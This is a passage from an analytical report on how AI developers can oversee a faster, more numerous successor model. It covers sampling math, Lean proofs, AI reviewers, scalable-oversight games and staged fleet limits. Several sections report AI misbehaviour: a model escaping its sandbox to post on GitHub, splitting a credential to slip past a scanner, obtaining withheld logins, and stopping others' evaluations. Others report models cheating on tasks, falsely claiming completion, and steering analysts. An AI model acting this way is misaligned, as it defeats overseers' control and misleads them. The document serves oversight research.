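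If the predecessor took 2 bad actions a day, the reviewers had a 36% chance of checking at least one each day. A successor with fifty times the output and the same rate of bad actions takes 100 a day. The reviewers' chance is then 33%, almost the same, because they still check 2,000 items a day and each is as likely to be bad as before. With either model, they find the problem after about three days on average, but by then the successor has taken about 300 bad actions, compared with about 6 for the predecessor.

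Spot checks therefore work well for faults that recur and do little harm each time. After finding one case, reviewers can search for others like it, and the developer can retrain the model. Spot checks work badly for a single irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, because reviewers who check 0.4% of the work would almost certainly miss it. They are also less effective when bad actions are clustered. If one agent takes all 100 bad actions during a single job and reviewers sample whole jobs, they can find those actions only if they pick that job.

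Checking the riskiest items first can greatly improve these odds. Suppose a program scores each item by warning signs, such as whether the agent used a password or changed a safety test, and the 2,000 highest-scoring items contain 60% of all bad actions. Reviewers who check those items have a 60% chance of seeing any given bad action, instead of 0.4%.

But if the program gives low scores to an unfamiliar kind of bad action, the reviewers will never see it, and picking items at random would have worked better. A developer can guard against this by using both methods. If reviewers check 1,500 items by score and 500 at random each day, and the successor takes 100 bad actions a day that get low scores, the random checks have a 9.5% chance of including one on a given day and a 63% chance over ten days. Finding one would also help the developer correct the scoring.

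### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can fully check some kinds of work. A proof in Lean, for example, consists of steps so simple that a small program called the kernel can confirm each one by fixed rules. Checking ten times as many proofs takes ten times as much computing power, but no human attention.

Lean changed what OpenAI could claim for its mathematical results during 2026. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on long-standing open problems, from sphere packing to group theory, each with a Lean proof. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, helped people write the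 manuscripts, and then translated the arguments into Lean. Finding the arguments took tokens that would cost about $2,000 at the public price of Sol, another OpenAI model.

According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a person checking the translation has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. At an hour per page, that saves a mathematician about six weeks of full-time work.

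Someone still has to read those twelve statements, because the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean's standard library, any number divided by zero is zero, and 3 − 5 is zero when both are natural numbers. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean. A bad definition can even produce a theorem that applies to nothing. If someone defines a "stable" flow by two conditions that no flow can meet at once, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all stable flows, since no counterexample can exist.

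On a public leaderboard that Lean runs for AI systems, the organisers promise to review new problem statements carefully, while a program verifies the solutions. OpenAI's August release listed the exact formal statements and the axioms each proof relies on, which makes this kind of review easier. But noze notes that the release's review status was "agent-reviewed" and that peer review had not yet begun.

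In October OpenAI published far more results than mathematicians could quickly check. The collection had 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs had Lean versions, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. If the manuscripts averaged 25 pages, about the length of each of the ten August results, they would total about 18,000 pages. At an hour per page, reading them would take more than nine working years.

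International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but that the group did not endorse the findings. The article also reports that experts usually need months or years to review a major result.

Even with a complete set of Lean proofs, mathematicians would still have a lot to do. The advisory group said that people need time to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). Other mathematicians objected to the release itself. According to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, a group named the Association for Human Mathematics called publishing more than 700 files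 at once a show of power instead of scholarship, and urged researchers to stop working with OpenAI. A developer can ignore this objection if it only wants to know whether a proof is correct, but not if it wants its staff to understand the research they are directing.

### Tests

Software tests are much weaker than proofs because each test checks only whether a program gives the right output for a chosen input. A program that sorts lists can pass a thousand tests and still crash on an empty list if nobody tested one. As with formal statements, an agent that misunderstands what a program is for may write a test with the same misunderstanding.

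At AI companies this problem extends to the tests of new models. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI agents generate data and environments for these tests and summarise and analyse the findings. They also report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. A developer can run such tests on every new version with little staff time, but passing them doesn't establish that a model is aligned in the way that passing a Lean check establishes that a proof is correct.

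### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is easy to measure, from fuzzy ones, where someone has to judge it. Leike wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues define fuzzy tasks more narrowly, as tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. According to *Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum post, a task can be fuzzy either because its goal is unclear or because the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether someone has reached it.

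Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides research into three kinds. In "number-go-up" research, people mainly check whether a score improved. Normal science takes more judgement to evaluate, though he thinks humanity has a good record of doing so. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate, because people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about checking that part.

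A number can make part of alignment research crisp. In weak-to-strong training, researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers, as a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) did 180 such training runs in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. On average, the weak supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, and the students trained on their answers were right 82.5% of the time. Training the strong model on the correct answers instead gave 86.3%. If that is the best possible accuracy, the students closed 3.3 points of the 7.1-point gap, or 46%.

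However, Goel and colleagues argue that a student could also learn things its supervisor knows and it doesn't, which would raise the best possible accuracy to 89.2%. Measured against that ceiling, the same students recovered only 33%. An AI agent could run thousands of these experiments and report a score for each, but people would still have to decide what the score should measure.

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike reports that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He is still optimistic because many parts of alignment research are measurable and people can read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does. For the remaining parts, he suggests letting models try many ideas, selecting the interesting findings and having models replicate them many times. Replication removes random mistakes, but copies that share a misconception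 will replicate the same wrong result.

A commenter on Leike's post objects that crisp tasks contain fuzzy ones. An agent that writes a program to run an experiment also decides what to plot, which patterns to mention and how to make the code readable. Together, these small decisions affect what the researchers conclude, and nobody can list them all for separate review. The objection is strongest for long projects, where one early decision may affect hundreds of later steps.

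The obvious way to test an answer may also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that alignment may lack tasks where AI systems can safely learn from the outcome. A developer can find out whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics by trying it, but testing whether a very capable model is safe by giving it full freedom could cause the disaster that the test was meant to prevent.

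### How accurate are AI reviewers?

A developer can add AI reviewers as fast as it adds agents. If reviewing an item takes a fifth of the computing power needed to produce it, reviewing everything adds 20% to the computing power used, whether the agents produce 10,000 items a day or 500,000. Software projects already use AI reviewers widely, but the large studies of them provide little evidence of how many faults they find.

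Zhong and colleagues found no combination of human and AI reviewers that consistently beat human reviewers alone on both speed and review quality. They judged quality by "review smells", which don't measure how many bugs a review catches. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), discussions in which people reviewed human-written code led to related code changes more often than discussions involving AI agents. This could mean the agents' comments were less useful, or that the code in those discussions needed fewer changes.

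Goel and colleagues could measure accuracy more directly because they used questions with known answers. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions from 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once with free answers. Nine models, some of them among the 39, then judged whether each free answer was right without seeing the correct one, as they would have to when reviewing new research. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the free answers from a smaller model in its own family that got 41% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 67% of those from a Llama model that got 51% right.

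Free-form answers are usually harder to get right than multiple-choice ones, so the judge probably accepted many wrong answers. It also ranked the two models in the wrong order. These are open models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are surely more accurate, but the agents whose work they have to review also produce harder material.

### When a weaker AI oversees a stronger one

A developer may want to use a model it already trusts to review a newer one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an AI that tries to defeat it, which they call Houdini. They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles, using the Elo system from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

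1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

where *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* its opponent's. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers. In theory, models below some minimum ability can't play a game at all. Above that minimum, their ratings rise in a straight line with ability until they have mastered the game. A simple counting game followed this pattern. In the more realistic games, general ability helped the two sides by different amounts. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general-ability score is 400 points above the first overseer's.

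| Game | What the opponent does | What greater general ability does | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers who try to identify it | Helps the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue opposite answers to a judge | Helps the judge but not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a fault in a working program | Helps the opponent more | 10.0% |
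| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Helps the overseer but not the opponent | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so this is barely better than no oversight. It is encouraging that more capable debaters weren't more successful at misleading the judge. Engels and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which interacting with a stronger AI improved the judge's accuracy. But they warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

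In Backdoor Code, a program with a backdoor still had to pass its original tests, so those tests could not catch the backdoor. AI reviewers did fairly well at finding the backdoors, and even the strongest opponents fooled the weakest overseers only about half the time. More capable models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. But the backdoors were often obvious to people, and a real one could be spread over many files.

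The estimates in the last column already allow for bootstrapping in several stages, which succeeds only if the overseer wins at every stage. Suppose that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides have the same general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. The final model is 800 points above the first overseer.

| Stages | Opponent's lead in general ability at each stage | Overseer wins a stage | Overseer wins every stage |
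|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 points | 85% | 27% |

Smaller stages make each contest easier for the overseer, but eight stages give the overseer more chances to lose, so four work best here. If the game favours the opponent even when both sides are equally able, a single stage appears to be best.

Engels and colleagues measure the size of a stage only by ability, so for an equal-quality successor it is zero. In the example the overseer would then win 91% of the time. But a faster or more numerous successor also gives the overseer more contests to win. To describe this, they propose a half-life of control, the time after which oversight has an even chance of having failed, if a single failure would be permanent:

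half-life = log(½) ÷ log(1 − *p*) × time between contests

where *p* is the chance of failure in each contest. An overseer that fails 1% of the time has an even chance of surviving 69 contests. With one contest a day, that takes 69 days. With fifty times the output and fifty contests a day, it takes 33 hours, although the successor is no better at deceiving anyone. The formula assumes that each failure is independent. If the overseer always misses the same trick, the first agent to try that trick will succeed.

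All four games are much simpler than real oversight. The models behaved badly because researchers told them to, and a model that escapes in a story might not manage it in practice. Engels and colleagues calculated the results for several stages from single contests instead of testing them directly. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing the games and shouldn't serve as estimates of how often a developer's oversight will fail.

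### Reviewers that share blind spots

An AI reviewer from the same family as the agent it reviews may share its misconceptions. Goel and colleagues wanted to measure such similarity without counting the agreement that two accurate models would show anyway. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match 82% of the time by chance. A simple measure of similarity is

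(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how much probability they give to each option.

All nine judges in their experiment tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores are partly deserved, because accurate models give better answers and also resemble an accurate judge. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. Using a judge from another company therefore doesn't remove the bias if that judge is still similar to the model it scores.

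They also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The later study of 71 models, described above, supports this finding, because two models that were both wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent as developers rely on them more. But these studies used questions with short answers, and none tested whether two models overlook the same mistake in a long research project.

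Even a few shared blind spots limit how much extra AI reviewers can help. Suppose all copies of a reviewer miss a share *b* of faults, and each copy independently catches a share *r* of the others. If *n* copies review every item, the share of faults that all of them miss is

*b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *r*)^*n*

The successor in the earlier example produces 5,000 faulty items a day. With *b* = 5% and *r* = 80%, the results are:

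| Copies reviewing each item | Share of faults missed | Faults missed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1,200 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 440 |
| 5 | 5.03% | about 250 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 250 |

The 100 human reviewers alone would miss 4,986 faults a day, so even one AI reviewer per item would be a great improvement. After about five copies, though, adding more copies of the same model would catch almost no additional faults. A different model would help if it caught some of the remaining 250 faults, and a developer could use Goel and colleagues' measure to choose one that makes different mistakes.

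People could also spot-check the items that the AI reviewers have approved. About one in 2,000 of these would be faulty, so the 100 people, who check 2,000 items a day between them, would see one faulty item a day on average. If they notice 70% of the faults they see, they have about an even chance each day of finding at least one. They could then use what they find to correct the AI reviewers or write an automatic test for that kind of fault. But people may have the same blind spots as the models, which learned much of what they know from human writing.

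## Which runs out first, reviewers' time or reviewers' understanding?

People can miss a fault in an AI agent's work because they didn't have time to look at the work, or because they looked at it and didn't recognise the fault. The remedy depends on which is more common.

### A test for the binding constraint

A constraint is binding if relaxing it improves the result. A restaurant with empty tables and one overworked cook can serve more people by hiring another cook, but not by buying more tables. In oversight, reviewers' time is binding if ten times as many equally skilled reviewers would catch more faults, and their understanding is binding if the same number of more skilled reviewers would.

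If reviewers pick items at random, then

share of faults caught = coverage × recognition

where recognition is the share of faults that reviewers notice in the items they check. In the earlier example, 100 reviewers cover 0.4% of the successor's work, which contains 5,000 faults a day. Suppose that 4,500 of these are ordinary programming mistakes and 500 are subtle, such as an experiment that doesn't measure what the agent claims. The reviewers recognise 70% of the ordinary faults they see but only 2% of the subtle ones. More skilled reviewers would recognise 90% and 40%.

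| Reviewers | Ordinary faults caught per day | Subtle faults caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 equally skilled | 126 | 0.4 |
| 100 more skilled | 16 | 0.8 |

Reviewers' time is the main limit on catching ordinary faults, and their understanding is the main limit on catching subtle ones. More of either would help at least a little with both kinds. But even if the developer hired 25,000 ordinary reviewers and had them check everything, they would miss 490 of the 500 subtle faults.

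A developer could run this test by planting faults in some work and giving it to the usual reviewers at their usual pace, to the same reviewers with far more time, and to specialists. Bowkis and colleagues propose a related exercise, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with help from agents. Neither exercise can measure how often people miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

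### The case for time

Each of an equal-quality successor's outputs is as checkable as before, so recognition stays the same and only coverage and response time get worse.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. They accept that people can now catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

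Carlsmith gives a reason for optimism about harder work too. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and researchers already judge work at that level when they read one another's papers. If people could solve alignment without AI, they would have to be able to recognise a solution. But he sees two problems with this argument. Researchers usually have good reason to think that a colleague was honestly trying to get a paper right, and they may not have that evidence about an AI. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing work is good, and more reviewers wouldn't settle that.

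People can judge some work without reading it. Carlsmith separates output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader could work through its claims or look into the authors' reputation and the peer review. For AI, process-focused evidence includes tests of how a model behaves on increasingly difficult problems. If people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get evidence about level 3.

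Evidence about how work is produced can save reviewers a lot of time, because it applies to everything the same process produces. If the successor has the same weights, tests of the predecessor still apply to single copies of the successor. But they don't cover groups of copies, and a model that is deliberately misleading its developer could behave well throughout the tests.

Carlsmith also points out that agents can keep working while people review their output, and that people need to step in only if they find a problem. At 0.4% coverage, though, these reviews are only spot checks, which give little protection against a single irreversible action.

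### When every part is right and the whole is wrong

Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, could evaluate new research in string theory. They would probably fail even if the job were split into small questions and AI systems debated each one for them. Human physicists might have the same problem if an AI produced superhuman string theory. A successor whose work is only as good as its predecessor's doesn't create this problem unless the predecessor already had, but its work as a whole can be harder to understand than any single part.

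Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could happen. In its overall safety assessment, the developer estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. Researchers can't safely test this directly, so they have to measure something else, such as how honestly the agent answers questions, and judge what the result implies about how it will behave when its actions have real consequences.

Even research with a precise score needs this kind of judgement. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* describes agents that tried to improve weak-to-strong training, and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. But someone has to decide whether a weak model is enough like a human supervisor for the score to matter.

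Scientists have often made such judgements badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, a developer could release a dangerous model based on a mistaken assessment before research corrected it.

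The last step of the assessment is to combine many results, and here the whole can be wrong even if reviewers have correctly judged every part. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten may rest on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how models come to behave as they do. In a simple version with made-up numbers, the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, which would make every paper misleading. Otherwise each paper has an independent 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all *n* papers mislead is

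0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^*n*

The chance that all the papers are misleading is 14.5% for one paper, just over 5% for ten, and still 5% for a thousand. Even a reader who checked each paper perfectly, and knew it had a 14.5% chance of being misleading, would be far too confident if they treated the ten as independent, because they would put the chance that all ten were misleading at about one in 240 million.

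Looking for these connections also takes time. Ten papers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. At one minute per pair, a reviewer could compare the ten papers in 45 minutes but would need more than four working years for the thousand. Checking every pair still wouldn't be enough, because groups of papers can depend on each other when no two of them do, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. If reviewers have to understand how the papers fit together, the amount of review needed therefore grows faster than the number of papers.

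In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), AI agents analysed data from David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs. Two AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the agents' analyses methodologically sound. But whether a result was statistically significant depended mostly on how the agents measured employment and whether they allowed for differences between restaurant chains. Someone who checked the analyses one at a time could approve nearly all of them without noticing this.

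More reviewers can help to find such choices, provided they don't all look for the same things. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), several AI analysts looked for alternative choices that might change published findings. For 41 of the 55 findings affected, only one analyst spotted the problem. One of the researchers, who had medical expertise, examined ten of the cases that had looked most serious. Of the five that came from the same AI tool, two seemed to change the paper's conclusions but relied on an alternative that was probably less defensible than the original choice, and three only slightly qualified the conclusions. An expert was still needed to decide which of the possible problems mattered, though one expert examining ten cases is a very small sample.

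### Ways to make the whole easier to judge

One response is to break the safety assessment into questions that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps if each question is easier than the original, but some questions, such as how relevant an experiment is, will still need judgement. Someone also has to combine the answers, and existing methods for doing this don't handle correlated uncertainty well.

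An agent could instead select a few key papers for people to read. That would save time, but people would have to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version, in which an agent carries out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. Accurate predictions would show that the new studies captured those conclusions. But if the original papers shared a mistake, the new studies could reproduce it and the predictions would still be accurate.

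Carlsmith is more hopeful that a large amount of easily checked research could help people judge research that is harder to check. For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists who don't know string theory can use the model to reach the same results. Agents could run many experiments like this to find out which methods let people judge work beyond their own knowledge. If that succeeds, running a successor in more copies could help reviewers understand its work, as well as produce more work they don't understand.

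A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that researchers can ultimately judge work on AI capabilities by objective measures, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas in alignment they have only fallible human judgement and may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith shares this worry about conceptual research. He thinks developers may not need major conceptual advances to build an AI researcher as good as the best human ones, but assumes they will need such advances on the way to superintelligence.

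### Learning a field takes time

Reviewers can also use extra time to gain understanding. Suppose the predecessor's agents take two years to complete a research programme in a new field, and a good scientist needs one year to learn the field. The scientist can then judge the second half of the work as it appears. A successor ten times as fast completes the programme in about ten weeks, while the scientist is still a beginner. Hiring nine more scientists doesn't help, because each of them also needs a year.

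If the developer instead ran ten times as many copies of the successor at the old speed, on ten such programmes, it would need ten scientists, but each would have the full two years. A shortage of understanding is therefore harder to fix when it is caused by higher speed than by more copies.

General experience doesn't replace knowledge of the particular work. Of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed, 13 had programmed for at least seven years, and several still found their agents' code hard to review. People who review an agent's code have to figure out afterwards how it works, which they would have learned along the way if they had written it themselves.

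Mitchell and colleagues warn of a slower effect. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if overloaded reviewers approve poor work, the next model may learn to produce work that such reviewers approve. A shortage of time now could then lead to faults that are harder to recognise later.

### An experiment with hidden preferences

People might learn a field faster if the agents explained their work, but they might also adopt the agents' preferences. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the Anthropic trial in which people chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time, tested how strong this effect can be. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the trial involved 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what. Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, and the other 11 chose to work without an agent.

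The analysts had to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. In doing so, they made four choices, each between two reasonable options. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

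A coin toss set the agent's preference, so analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. They would have agreed with it 86% of the time if they followed it in 72% of choices and ignored it in the other 28%. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives separate rates for the four choices, from 81% for which farms to include to 92% for how to measure productivity.

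Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for its own changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their explanations, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half thought the final recommendation was more their own judgement than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

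The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. If there were about 25 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap this large. The analysts had calculated results by then and knew how large a benefit would justify expansion. As Obozrevatel notes, though, the agent's earlier advice could have affected those calculations.

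The researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences and studied only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* points out. The agents may also have prevented mistakes. Three of the 50 analysts with an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 without one, but those without an agent were less experienced on average.

The published accounts describe no comparison between analysts with more and less time, so it is unclear whether more time would have weakened the agents' influence. There is reason to doubt that it would have helped much, because the analysts who changed their minds had already had time to form a view. Many of those with agents could also probably have spent longer on their choices, since the median analyst with an agent finished in 65 minutes, while the median analyst without one took 90. Extra time might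 help if analysts used it to study the best case for the other option, perhaps made by a second agent, but it would probably help less if they spent it talking to the same agent.

More analysts wouldn't have helped either. In the trial, coin tosses decided which way each person was pushed, but copies of one model would usually share a preference. If a hundred analysts worked with copies that all pushed them towards the same option as strongly as in the trial, about 86 would choose it, and a manager could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

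### When something else is the constraint

Agents may have to wait for experiments or decisions before review becomes the constraint. Suppose agents can propose 10,000 experiments a week, the developer's chips can run 200, and the staff can review 400 results properly. Ten times as many agents would still produce only 200 results a week, and the staff could review all of them. If the experiments were small enough for the chips to run 5,000 a week, the staff could properly review only 8% of the results.

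Carlsmith says that empirical alignment research often needs much less computing power than capabilities research. Review may therefore become the constraint sooner in alignment research than in other AI research. He makes an exception for work that requires running many versions of a model's initial training, which would use a lot of computing power.

Waiting for human decisions can also hold agents back. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at AI companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. If a committee meets once a month, agents that finish their work on the first day must still wait for the meeting. A successor with fifty times the output also gives the committee much more evidence to consider in that one meeting. Pistillo and colleagues also expect oversight to weaken for a reason unrelated to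 volume. Once agents choose the research priorities, staff may no longer know which goals the agents are pursuing or why.

These limits slow research but don't necessarily prevent harm. An agent can break into a computer system without running a large experiment or getting a committee's approval, so a company can respond too slowly even when a shortage of chips is delaying its research.

### Which constraint binds in which case

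The table shows what is likely to limit oversight of an equal-quality successor in typical cases. Outputs are separable if people can judge each one without knowing the others.

| Task | Outputs | Actions | Example | Likely constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Separable | Reversible | Fixing unrelated bugs | Neither time nor understanding, if the tests are good |
| Crisp | Separable | Irreversible | Deleting old records under a written rule | Time, because someone has to check before each deletion |
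| Crisp | Interdependent | Reversible | Building a large program from many parts | Understanding, if all the parts pass their tests but nobody knows how they work together |
| Crisp | Interdependent | Irreversible | Changing the only copy of a database in many steps | Response time, because one wrong step affects all the later ones |
| Fuzzy | Separable | Reversible | Drafting unrelated reports for experts | Time, if the experts can judge a single report |
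| Fuzzy | Separable | Irreversible | Sending medical advice to patients | Time, if qualified staff read each message first |
| Fuzzy | Interdependent | Reversible | Exploring a new research field | Understanding, especially if the agents are very fast |
| Fuzzy | Interdependent | Irreversible | Deciding whether to deploy the next model | Understanding, because more reviewers may share the same mistaken assumption |

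## Can a developer limit speed and copy count while a new model is being checked?

A developer can run a new model at less than full speed, and in fewer copies than its chips allow, while the model is being checked. Training largely fixes the quality of each copy, but the developer chooses the speed and the number of copies each time it runs the model. It can start with a few slow copies, add more in stages, and go back to a few within hours if something goes wrong.

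The developer has to limit both speed and copy count. Putting more copies on each server would slow each copy, but fuller batches produce more tokens in total, so reviewers would have more work. Capping an agent's actions per hour may also be better than capping its tokens per second, because an agent can do little harm while it is only reasoning.

### A fleet that grows with review

In the earlier example, 100 reviewers check 2,000 items a day. Suppose the predecessor's 10,000 items a day come from 1,000 copies that produce 10 each. The successor could run as 10,000 copies that produce 50 each, but the developer sets two rules. Reviewers must check at least 20% of the work, as before, and no agent may do more than 2.5 hours of work, measured at the predecessor's speed, before someone can stop it. These rules limit the fleet, meaning all the copies that run at once:

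highest speed, as a multiple of the predecessor's = 2.5 hours ÷ response time

most copies = items reviewers can check per day ÷ (required coverage × items per copy per day)

| Stage | Response time | Required coverage | Speed | Copies | Items per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 hours | 20% | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 20% | 2.5 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 hour | 2% | 2.5 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
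| 4 | 30 minutes | 0.4% | 5 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

In stage 2 the developer has shortened its response time, so each copy can run 2.5 times as fast. But the reviewers still check only 2,000 items a day, so the developer has to cut the number of copies to 400. To reach stage 3, it needs either ten times as many reviewers or a good reason to accept lower coverage.

A clean record could be such a reason. After 20 working days the reviewers have checked 40,000 items. If they found no serious faults, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious faults is below 3 in 40,000, provided the reviewers picked items at random and would have recognised every serious fault. That rate could still mean seven or eight serious faults a day at stage 3 and almost 38 at stage 4. For the developer to be equally confident of at most one a day at stage 4, the reviewers would have to check 1.5 million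 items without finding any, which would take three years. So human review alone can't quickly justify a full-sized fleet. The developer would also need AI reviewers it has good reason to trust, or it would have to withhold the permissions that let agents do serious damage.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have tried

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from its internal agent tools for 24 hours. According to the model's system card, a document describing its tests, only a small group could use the model while staff ran about a dozen assessments, including a replay of a week of real coding requests. Staff found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and research leaders lifted the block. In wider use, early versions of the model then did things the tests hadn't revealed. When a researcher asked one to stop a single evaluation, it also stopped all of other people's similar evaluations.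 In other cases the model obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

Anthropic explains that many of the worst behaviours are rare, and that a small group of testers can't use a model in as many ways as a whole company can. If a behaviour occurs in one interaction in 100,000, a test of 1,000 interactions has a 1% chance of including it. Running fewer copies therefore leads to fewer failures, but the developer takes longer to learn what kinds of failure to expect.

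*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model, designed to work alone for very long periods, that OpenAI withdrew after its staff had started using it. In one experiment, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then posted the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, following the benchmark's instructions instead. On another task, a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two and joined the pieces later.

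OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs. It also added a monitor that follows an agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and, after several weeks, had seen no serious circumvention.

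A speed limit is of little use to a developer that doesn't notice what its agents are doing. The July attack on Hugging Face led to wider restrictions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week later. With a response time of a week, the rule in the example would limit each agent to 1.5% of the predecessor's speed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards,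 and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026).

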